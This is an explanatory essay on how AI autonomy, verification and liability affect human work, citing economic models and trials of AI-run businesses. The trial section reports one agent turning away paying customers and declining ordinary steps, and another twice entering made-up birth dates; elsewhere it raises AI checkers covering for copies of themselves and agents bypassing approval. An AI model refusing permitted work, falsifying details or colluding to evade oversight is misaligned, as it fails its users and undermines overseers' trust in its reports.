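Buyers showed no sign of valuing a game more because a human had designed it. Across the studies, they bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent gap between these figures is well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers also could not tell which games humans had designed. On average, they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of having a human designer and the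 human-designed games a 58% chance.

This is good evidence against a general premium for human involvement, but the test was limited because an AI wrote the code for every game and players never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann note that a relationship with the producer might make customers prefer human work even if a label does not, and that their results may not apply to star musicians or authors.

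AI also competes directly with people in markets for images. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online marketplace for creative goods. Goldberg told Stanford's business school that the results suggest AI output substitutes for the human work that goes into it.

Artists may earn a premium if buyers are thinking about AI art. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which people valued a human-made piece more highly when they compared it with work labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. If buyers cannot see the difference, the premium depends on labels they believe. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) therefore treats proof of human origin as something workers need to earn that premium.

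Verification is less of a problem in therapy and care, where the customer usually meets the worker. The same paper argues that therapy clients pay partly for the attention of someone who has chosen to be there and is accountable for the result. It also cautions that today's care workers, who are disproportionately women, migrants and people on low incomes, might not receive the premium. An agency could charge families more for a human carer and keep the difference, particularly if people who had lost other jobs were competing for the work.

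## Levels of autonomy and who sets the goals

People might also keep a place in production by directing machines rather than working beside them. How much directing is left for them depends on how autonomous the machines are. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and mentions the car industry's levels of driving automation. Newer scales cover AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a request by browsing, running code or using other software. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers grade agents by how well they perform tasks, by the agent's role, or by the user's role. Grading by the user's role suits this question best because it shows what is left for a person to do.

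### One product launch at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the user's role. The paper illustrates the levels with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. The table instead applies them to a manager and an agent launching a new phone.

| Level and role | How the launch goes | Control the manager keeps |
|---|---|---|
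| 1. Operator | The manager plans the launch and asks the agent for rivals' prices or a draft advertisement. | The agent acts only on request or after approval. |
| 2. Collaborator | They plan together. The manager sets the price while the agent books advertising. | The manager can edit the agent's work or take it over. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and runs the launch, but asks which customers matter most and how the advertising should sound. | The manager can give detailed feedback and ask for changes. |
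| 4. Approver | The agent chooses the price, customers and shops. It asks only for a missing password or a signature on a large contract. | The manager can refuse consequential acts, and can say beforehand which acts need approval. |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything. If a shop refuses the phone, it finds another. | The manager can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. |

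The manager's influence drops sharply between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of phone buyers the firm wants to attract, while a level 4 agent would ask the manager to approve its own choice. The manager can still block a bad plan at level 4, but may never hear about better alternatives.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. All five versions of their example use the same AI model and tools. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised on a narrow task such as background calculations. Developers also choose what an agent can access. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that can read but not change a company's records can run with high autonomy at little risk.

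A company employee who could do a job alone may still need a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to AI at the oil company ExxonMobil in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They first rate what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then decide how much autonomy to allow, based on the possible damage, whether people could undo it, and who would answer for it. In one case they deliberately gave a highly capable data-engineering agent less autonomy than it could have handled.

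The test that Feng and colleagues propose makes capability and design harder to separate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person then gives it more and more help until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs to do so determines its autonomy level. But an agent might need help because it can't continue, or because its developers told it to wait for approval. Better models will remove the first need, while the second will remain until somebody changes the design.

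Outsiders also have difficulty seeing what developers have chosen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, all operating at level 2 or above. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

The levels also do not guarantee that a person is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. If an AI launch manager uses a level 1 pricing tool, the operator directing the tool's every step is a machine. A firm could therefore consist mostly of low-autonomy agents and still have only one person, the one who made the first request.

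### What "the top" means

People who expect humans to stay "at the top" may mean that humans will keep any of five powers. The table gives a case in which someone at an automated phone company holds only one of them.

| Power | Somebody who has only this power |
|---|---|
| Choosing final aims | A founder writes into the company's charter that it must make phones for blind people, then gives away all the shares and leaves. |
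| Choosing sub-goals | An AI system that runs the company hires a designer to decide which features the next model should have. |
| Approving acts | An engineer must sign each batch, but has no say in what the company makes and cannot halt the line. |
| Being able to stop the system | A safety officer can shut down the plant in an emergency but cannot give it any other instruction. |
| Owning the result | A child owns the company through a trust, and receives the profits without any right to vote or intervene. |

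At level 5, the user makes the original request and can still stop the agent, but no longer chooses sub-goals or approves actions. The levels do not cover ownership, which is a matter of law.

People's initial instructions can leave a lot for the system to decide. Zheng and colleagues distinguish agents that pursue a goal people have set from agents at the highest level of autonomy, for which people set only policies and limits. Owners might ask the first kind of agent for a phone that sells for under $200. They might tell the second kind to stay within the law and risk no more than $10 million, and let it decide whether to make phones at all.

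Final aims matter less when they are vague. Two owners might both ask their systems for the highest profit, and one system might build hearing aids while the other builds gambling machines. Each owner chose the final aim, but the system chose what to build, which is the sub-goal that affects everyone else. Keeping people in charge of final aims therefore protects little unless they also choose some of the sub-goals.

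### Stepping up to manager, chief executive and owner

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that people will move up as AI takes over the work below them. He first made the case in a January 2025 essay, *The future of humanity is in management*, parts of which went into a later book chapter, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. The chapter describes three steps. First, a software engineer leads a team of virtual programmers, and a writer edits the work of a staff of virtual journalists. When AI can do those jobs too, people become chief executives of their own companies. When AI can also be the chief executive, people remain as owners, and humanity becomes "the board of directors for the economy and the world".

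Somebody has to assign tasks to AI, correct its drafts and decide what is good enough, but it is less clear whether there is enough of this work for everyone. Suppose a magazine has 20 writers and AI lets each of them direct 20 virtual ones. Each writer can now produce as much as the whole staff used to, so all 20 keep their jobs only if readers want 20 times as many articles. Crawford expects cheap services to create a great deal of new demand, such as for personal tutors and custom software among people who could never afford them. That could happen in some fields, but demand has to grow on this scale for every worker to move into managing AI.

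The supply of virtual staff seems to be less of a problem. Crawford estimates that by about 2037 the United States will have enough computing power for 100 AI assistants per person. The estimate uses the lowest of Restrepo's figures for the brain's computing power, and using the highest would delay the date by about eight years.

Being a chief executive is also work, and Crawford expects it to become easier. AI employees don't need to be recruited or motivated, and they never quarrel or quit, so people without today's executive skills could run companies. Founders would also need less money to start, and could serve markets too small to support a human team.

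If every adult ran a business selling to consumers, the average business would take in as much as the average adult spends. But nothing would ensure that sales were spread evenly, and if anyone could hire the same AI staff, competition would push prices down towards the cost of that staff. A founder would then earn more than that cost only by contributing something rivals lack. Crawford names taste, judgement, vision and courage. These may be scarce, but they would stay valuable only as long as AI couldn't supply them.

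Crawford introduces each new step because AI might master the one before, and does not claim that either job is beyond AI. In the blog post *Management is the Near Future*, Jeff Kaufman also expects people to manage AI, but concedes that AI may soon be very good at managing. People might then be most useful doing physical work under an AI's close direction, like a driver following satellite navigation. The newsletter article *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?* goes further and suggests that AI could run large organisations without a large class of managers. Businesses have begun to test AI managers, but these arguments do not depend on how well today's systems perform.

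The last step is different because being an owner is not a job. Crawford writes that people will still be owners "even if and when humans no longer have to work". Their income would come from property, so only people who have property could fill this role. The law on who may own things keeps AI from taking it, and improvements in AI do not change that law by themselves.

An AI system might predict what an owner wants better than the owner can, but the owner's wishes would remain the standard for judging the prediction. This is a good reason to ask people what they want, but it does not make them necessary for output. Crawford himself suggests that capital alone might drive production, without labour limiting it.

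Crawford insists that owners must actually govern. They should question their AI advisers, verify facts, order audits and replace systems that perform badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI activity will become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Crawford replies that AI can help people keep up by summarising information, explaining the law and checking other AI systems. The systems doing the checking would have to be different models from those they check, because copies of one model might cover for each other.

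Using AI to audit and summarise the work of other AI systems helps more with the volume of information than with the loss of control. If one AI system runs a company, another audits it and a third summarises the audit, a director can read the summary in five minutes. But the director is then relying on three systems' judgements about what matters. Unless people can check such work well enough, their control is only nominal.

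### Workers, solvers and the room at the top

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) offers a more exact way to ask how many people could step up. Its model builds on the economist Luis Garicano's work, in which firms save experts' time by sending them only the hard problems.

Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of problems they can solve alone. A solved problem is worth one unit of output. Workers attempt the problems, and when they fail they may ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each request takes a fraction h of the time the solver has, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

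n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is one half, a solver can support four workers who each solve half their problems, or ten who solve 80%. Better workers ask less often, so the best solvers team up with the best workers.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can work on problems alone or act as a worker or a solver. Non-autonomous AI can only advise people. Compute is plentiful compared with human time, but there are still more problems than people and machines can attempt.

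The next table shows wages in the paper's illustrative case, where h is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. Basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and advanced AI solves 85%. The novice can solve no problems alone, and the expert can solve all of them.

| | Novice's wage | Expert's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, non-autonomous | 0.43 | 1.56 |
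| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, non-autonomous | 0.85 | 1.24 |

A novice earns more when AI can only advise than when it can also work autonomously. With help from advanced AI, the novice solves 85% of problems in both cases. An autonomous AI could be solving problems itself instead of advising, so the novice's employer has to pay for its time, which takes half of what the novice produces. When AI can only advise, some of it sits idle, so competition makes the advice free and the novice keeps the full output of 0.85.

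The expert, by contrast, earns more when AI is autonomous. An expert can supervise about 13 autonomous AI workers, solve the 15% of problems they cannot, and keep 2.00 after paying for the AI. Non-autonomous AI cannot supply these workers, and its free advice competes with the expert's own. Autonomous AI always lowers the wage of a person who knows exactly as much as it does, from 1.00 to 0.85 in the advanced case.

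These results help explain why AI assistants have mostly helped less experienced staff, while other evidence suggests that AI replaces beginners. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a customer-support centre where an AI that advised agents raised the productivity of the less skilled ones and did little for experienced ones. They also cite job advertisements, which fell for entry-level office jobs and rose for executives after ChatGPT's release, and read this as a sign that firms see AI as a basic worker. But advertisements can change for other reasons, so this evidence supports the model only weakly.

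In the model, people move up into management at first, much as Crawford predicts, but most of them have to move back down as AI improves. Before AI, 24% of people in the example are solvers. Basic autonomous AI raises the share to 47% by taking over routine work and creating demand for supervision. Advanced autonomous AI lowers it to at most 15%, because nobody who knows less than the AI can be a solver. If AI could solve 99% of problems, at most 1% of people would be solvers.

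Those who step down still have work in this model because there are always more problems to attempt. They may earn more than before, as the novice does. But solvers are at the top only in the sense that they handle exceptions, like the approver at level 4 who helps an agent past an obstacle. The model does not cover where the problems come from or who decides which are worth solving.

### When compute outruns the supply of problems

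In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Garicano (2025) asks what happens when there is more compute than problems to use it on. The answer depends on whether AI is autonomous.

If compute is scarce, people earn a wage because their work saves compute, as in Restrepo's model. If there is a glut of compute and AI is autonomous, machines can fill every opening. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, a few experts handle what it can't solve, and most income goes to whoever owns the openings. If there is a glut of compute but every piece of work still needs a human act, human time limits output and all income goes to labour. Wages also become more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has excellent free advice.

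Garicano gives radiology as an example of the last case, because difficult scans and legal liability keep a person involved each time. Better AI would remove only the first reason, as with airline pilots.

A glut may never arrive, because entrepreneurs can create new openings. Garicano calls the cost of doing so C. It includes specifying the job, supplying data, checking the result and arranging payment. If AI working alone produces z_AI on an average problem, entrepreneurs keep creating openings as long as C is less than z_AI. They stop only when compute has become scarce enough to earn a rent of

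r = z_AI − C.

Low-skilled people therefore become redundant only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the openings, and new openings cost too much to create. Garicano concludes that governments can help by lowering this cost, C, for example through better rules on data access, liability and payments.

Positive wages can still be very low. The table combines Garicano's rent with Ide and Talamàs's formula for a novice whom AI helps, again with h at one half and AI that solves 85% of problems.

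| Cost of creating an opening | Rent of compute | Novice's wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0 | No work |

At a cost of 0.80, Garicano's condition holds and the novice has a job, but the job pays a tenth of what it does at 0.25. Like comparative advantage, the condition ensures work but not a living wage. The condition also assumes that the thousandth new opening costs no more to create than the first. If entrepreneurs use up the easy ideas, C will rise, although AI that helps specify and check work could lower it again.

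### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should never build the most autonomous agents. They define an agent as fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. This definition differs from that of level 5. A level 5 agent confined to a simulated world would not qualify. An agent that could write any code might qualify even if it usually asked for approval, because it might be able to bypass the approval step.

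Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news reports to consider how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They find both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency, but find that risks to privacy, security and safety grow as people give up control. An agent with access to a bank account can buy things for its owner, but it could also empty the account. Errors can compound when no one checks the steps in between, and an agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches its developers did not foresee.

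Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is strong evidence for keeping people involved in irreversible decisions, but weaker evidence about ordinary business, where most mistakes do less harm and people also make many mistakes themselves.

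Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 probably outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow for exceptions, such as cases where the information is so complex that a person who intervened would only add errors. Supporters of AGI hope it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the benefit would remain if people kept that control.

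Ide and Talamàs find that, in their model, autonomous AI always produces more than non-autonomous AI, because machines that are only allowed to advise sometimes sit idle. Their model leaves out accidents and security breaches, so the result does not refute Mitchell and colleagues, but it helps explain why firms would want autonomy even if the risks are real.

Speed adds to the pressure to drop human approvals. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that AI works 10 to 100 times faster than people. Suppose an agent takes one minute for each step of a launch and a manager takes ten minutes to approve it. A firm that approves every step completes one every 11 minutes. A rival that approves every tenth step averages one every two minutes, and a rival that approves nothing completes one every minute. As agents get faster, approvals make up more of the delay, so dropping them becomes more tempting.

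The risk of mistakes gives firms a reason to limit autonomy even when more of it would be faster, since launching a phone quickly is worth little if it catches fire. Zheng and colleagues expect most business uses to stay at the three lower levels of their scale, where people give the instructions or supervise the work. They contrast an agent that edits code, whose changes people can undo, with one that controls a chemical process. A firm that would have to pay for a chemical accident itself has good reason to keep people involved.

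Competition is most dangerous when a firm gains speed by dropping human approvals and others bear the damage. A cautious firm may then lose customers to a reckless one, even if both would prefer that everyone kept the approvals. A rule that applied to every firm would remove this disadvantage. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew a certificate whenever they changed the agent's model, its tools or the setting in which it works. Such a limit could keep people in production long after their help was no longer needed, though it would reduce output somewhat.

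## Checking machine work and answering for it

A manager who approves an AI agent's decisions protects the firm only if the manager can tell good decisions from bad ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a shortage of this ability will limit the economy once machines can do almost any work cheaply. They reject Restrepo's conclusion that people would not be missed. In Restrepo's model, machines can also do the checking if they have enough compute, but Catalini and colleagues argue that the economy will still need people for it.

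### Two costs and four kinds of work

In their model, every task has a cost to automate, c_A, and a cost to verify, c_H:

c_A = H/(K × D)

c_H = w × t/S

H is the complexity of the task, K is compute, and D is the stock of public and private knowledge that AI can draw on. For checking, w is an expert's pay, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. More compute lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify. Experience lowers the cost to verify because experts can often foresee a failure.

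A firm automates a task if c_A is less than the firm would pay a person to do the task. It can afford to check the result if c_H is below its safety budget. The next table applies these conditions to four tasks at a phone company that pays people $100 a task and will spend up to $40 on a check. S is 10, and all the costs are invented.

| Task | Cost to automate | Days before a mistake shows | Cost to verify | Kind of work | With ten times the compute |
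|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the alarm clock | $2 | 1 | $10 | Safe industrial: cheap to automate and to check | Safe industrial |
| Choosing a battery supplier | $20 | 730 | $7,300 | Runaway risk: cheap to automate, too costly to check | Runaway risk |
| Repairing a wet phone | $400 | 3 | $30 | Human artisan: costly to automate, cheap to check | Safe industrial |
| Judging whether a recruit will fit in | $800 | 365 | $3,650 | Pure tacit: too costly to automate or to check | Runaway risk |

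Ten times as much compute divides the automation costs by ten, so machines take over all four tasks. People can still afford to check only two. Catalini and colleagues call the difference the measurability gap,

Δm = m_A − m_H,

where m_A is the share of tasks worth automating and m_H is the share that people can afford to check. Here the gap grows from zero to one half. But a gap of zero is not necessarily safe. Even at the start, a machine chooses the battery supplier and nobody checks its choice. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from such tasks rather than from the gap itself.

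They also write that people's capacity to check strictly caps the value that machines can create. Their production formula gives a weaker result. Effective labour is

L = (S × T)^(1−a) × (M + s × N)^a,

where T is the time people spend directing and checking, M is their routine work, N is the work of AI agents, and s is the share of that work that people can verify. The elasticity of substitution between the two brackets is one, so output needs checkers, but a fixed number of them doesn't cap it. A cap appears only if s falls as fast as N grows, for instance because each piece of machine work takes up a fixed amount of somebody's time.

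### Why human checking could undermine itself

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink as machines take over the junior work that trains them. In the simpler version of their model, experience grows each year by

M + P − δS,

where P is time spent practising, for example in simulations, and δ is the rate at which experience fades. It eventually settles at (M + P)/δ. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and 5% of experience fades each year. S then settles at 10, as in the phone company. If machines cut routine work to 15% of people's time, S eventually falls to 5 and checks cost twice as much. Checking a phone repair now costs $60, which is over the budget. Raising practice to 35% of people's time would prevent this.

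Half of that decline would take about 14 years, and machines may be much better at checking by then. The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from checking, but a doctor who compares an AI's diagnosis with what later happens to the patient presumably does learn. The drop in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fits the argument, but it shows only that fewer beginners are getting these jobs, not that there will later be a shortage of experts.

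Experts' pay also complicates the argument about juniors. Catalini and colleagues consider a case in which pay rises faster than experience. If an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, that expert's checks cost twice as much. A less experienced workforce would then make checks cheaper, but the argument requires it to make them more expensive. The argument still works if a shortage of experts pushes up their pay.

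Experts may also train their own replacements. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction shows the next system what to do. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Experts as a group might do better if they withheld their knowledge, but each has a reason to sell it before someone else does. Catalini says in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* that the process appears first in software, where feedback is fastest, and also affects financial modelling and medical triage.

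The same corrections could teach machines to find errors, which would make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues partly rule this out by definition, because once a machine can perform a check, such as running a standard test on a program, they count it as ordinary execution rather than human verification. The checking left for people is therefore scarce by definition, and the open question is how much will remain. Catalini told Farsight that machines might match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade. If so, checking may be only a temporary role for people.

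Firms may also skip checks they could afford. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 designs, ten of them are faulty, and each faulty one does $5,000 of damage. Checking costs $30 per design and finds every fault. The firm would spend $30,000 to prevent $50,000 of damage, so checking is worthwhile for society. But if the firm pays for only a fifth of the damage, skipping the checks costs it $10,000 and saves it $30,000. It will check only if it bears at least 60% of the damage.

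Something like this already happens with software. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that AI produces more code than people can realistically audit, and that companies often ship it anyway. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)N,

where τ is how closely the agents' conduct matches what people want. If agents do 1,000 tasks, people verify 60% of them and τ is 0.9, X equals 40 tasks. Catalini and colleagues call this a Trojan horse because it passes for useful output while using up resources and storing up trouble. In the worst case, which they call a hollow economy, measured output soars while people get less and less of what they wanted.

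Skipping checks isn't always a mistake, however. If only five of the 1,000 designs were faulty, checking would cost $30,000 and prevent $25,000 of damage. Even a firm that paid for all the damage would be right to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also finds that a small change in the ability of a worker or an AI can abruptly move a task from human work to checked AI work, or from checked to unchecked AI work. Human checking could therefore look secure until shortly before firms abandon it.

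### When AI checks AI

If AI systems could check one another reliably, human time would no longer limit how much work anyone could verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to try this because it is cheap, but they warn that a checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose an AI gets ten jobs out of 100 wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of these mistakes leaves one, and a second checker with unrelated blind spots might leave almost none. If the first checker shares the AI's blind spots, it might leave six mistakes, and ten more checkers of the same kind might leave the same six.

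AI models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

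Taking a vote among models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote couldn't show which one.

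Still, a second model can find real mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation that an AI had written. Two reviews by the original model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 57%. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, and a weaker outside model did no better than the original, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

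These results support the warning about shared blind spots but don't establish how large the problem is. Catalini and colleagues assume that using AI as the checker makes AI drift away from human intentions much faster. Human reviewers also miss mistakes, particularly when they are tired or have too much to read, so AI checking could still be better than the checks people would actually do.

If the only evidence that an AI checker is reliable is its own report or that of a similar system, using it just shifts the question of trust from the work to the checker. People can solve this problem by gathering independent evidence. They can plant known errors, as Song did, and count how many the checker finds, or they can inspect a random sample of finished work themselves. If they inspect 1,000 items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all items are faulty, whether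 the firm made 100,000 items or 100 million. Human checking therefore doesn't always have to grow with output.

Sampling works less well for rare disasters. A fault rate of 0.3% among 100 million items would mean 300,000 faulty ones, and a single fault could matter more than all the rest. A sample is also a poor guide to next year's work if the system or its circumstances change. And people must be able to recognise a fault reliably, which may be harder with advanced AI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to oversee. Some testers also say they now get far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

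### Quick checks and slow ones

A computer-checked mathematical proof needs very little trust in whoever produced it. The proof is written in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. A proof may have taken thousands of AI agents to find, but an ordinary computer can check it without anyone understanding how they found it. Catalini and colleagues cite proofs and AI predictions of how proteins fold as results that are easy to verify.

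People still have to check that the proof covers what they need the program to do. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts customers by age, and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A useless program that deletes every customer could be correctly proved to meet this condition, because an empty list is never out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same customers as the input.

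AI can help to write such conditions, but it can repeat its own misunderstandings. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes reducing this risk by having AI write each specification in two very different formal languages and comparing the results. Incorrect pairs still agreed 22% of the time on one set of programming problems, down from 25%, and 6% of the time on another, down from 10%.

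At the other extreme, a company may not know for years whether a battery lasts, a drug has delayed side effects or a strategy pays off. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, which chemists could make before anyone knew its long-term effects. An AI system working on such problems can do well on early indicators, such as quarterly profits, while the real result gets worse.

Human experts also have to judge long-term plans before the results are known. A director who approves a five-year strategy today is forecasting that it will work. If AI forecasts better than the director, the director's approval makes the strategy no more likely to succeed. Slow feedback is a good reason for caution, but only a weak reason to think people will remain the better judges. It might instead encourage firms to find faster tests. Engineers can age a battery in a hot chamber rather than wait five years,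 and the test works whether a person or a machine runs it.

Better tests could ease the bottleneck more generally. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that AI agents often make work cheaper to produce but not equally cheap to defend, which discourages firms from assembling products out of many suppliers' AI services. It adds that this effect should fade where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools.

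### Who answers for the result

Catalini and colleagues include some of the burden of liability in the cost to verify. A venture capitalist might review an investment in an afternoon but remain answerable for it for years, and that continuing liability raises the cost even when no one is checking anything. But one party can do the checking while another bears the liability. For example, a laboratory can test a phone, and an insurer that never inspects it can pay for any fires the phone causes.

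The law reserves some roles for human beings ("natural persons") and lets companies fill others. The table gives rules from the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

| Role | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Director | In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human. |
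| Signatory | Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its annual and quarterly reports. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. |
| Licensed professional | Under EU medicines law, a "qualified person" with set training and experience must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can release it. |
| Auditor | In the UK, a firm can be a company's auditor, but a named individual must sign the report on its behalf. |

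Under Britain's Companies Act, signing an audit report does not expose the individual to any civil liability they would not otherwise have had. The client sues the firm, which has the money and the insurance. But a company can't go to prison, and AI systems are not legal persons that could pay damages or serve a sentence. A human signatory therefore gives the state someone to punish, and the threat of punishment might make that person more careful.

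Whether these roles involve real work depends on what the person can find out and change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a person in a process may see too little, get involved too late, lack the resources to check the work or have no authority to stop it. The EU's qualified person can avoid all four problems because they have access to the manufacturing records and the power to hold back a batch. If machines tested medicines perfectly, however, the qualified person would still have to sign, even though their judgement would add nothing.

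Courts sometimes require people who sign machine-produced work to check it as well. In 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking that the cases existed, which would not have taken long. The court did not object to lawyers using AI, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

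English courts apply a similar rule to company directors. After the trader Nick Leeson's hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified three of its former directors, although none of them had made the trades. The court held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. The same principle, which assumes that supervision is possible, would make it hard for a human director to leave a company to an AI system and plead ignorance when something went wrong.

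Holding a person liable improves the outcome only if that person can reduce the risk. Suppose an automated plant has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 million, so the expected damage is $10,000 a year. If a $2,000 inspection would halve the risk for a year, a director who had to pay for accidents would order it, because it would cut the expected damage by $5,000. If no inspection could reduce the risk, the director would demand $10,000 more in pay or buy insurance. The plant would be no safer, and the director's only role would be to take the blame.

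Much of the income from answering for machines might therefore go to capital rather than labour. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing results, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". A company that does this needs reserves to pay claims and good records of past failures to set its prices. It needs people to check the work only where this saves more in claims than it costs. If AI became better at estimating and preventing failures, the owners of the reserves could earn this income with hardly any staff.

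The reserved roles would not provide many jobs either. British law sets no general limit on how many companies one person can direct, so a single director could serve hundreds of automated firms, though supervising them all properly would be hard. If the job only required someone to lend their name, almost anyone could do it, and competition would push the fee down towards the expected cost of the penalties. Where those penalties are fines and damages, the cheapest candidates would be people with no assets, and accident victims could recover nothing from them.

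## Tests of businesses and factories run without people

One person could direct hundreds of automated companies only if the companies mostly ran themselves. By December 2026 several groups had put AI agents in charge of businesses to test how well the agents could run them. Most of the agents lost money, and in every real business people either did some of the work or stood by to stop the agent.

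### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, launched fifteen real online businesses for AI models to run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five based on its own ideas. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and that the agents could create other agents to help them. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required each business to deliver within 24 hours and to sell a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

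After 77 hours all fifteen businesses had lost money. The table uses the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Claude Fable 5.2 took in $698, mostly for funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need to get permits. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

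Claude's revenue and losses imply that its five businesses spent about $1,710. If they had sold as well as people do, at a 4% purchase rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. That would have been close to breaking even, not counting the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

The agents were meant to work without people, but GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude would not enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini finished tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice made up birth dates. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because such forms require a person's details. Unless the rules change, either a person has to supply those details or the agent has to give false ones.

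### Agents told only to make money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial with far fewer rules. Seven agents, each running a different model, got $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites, but no customers.

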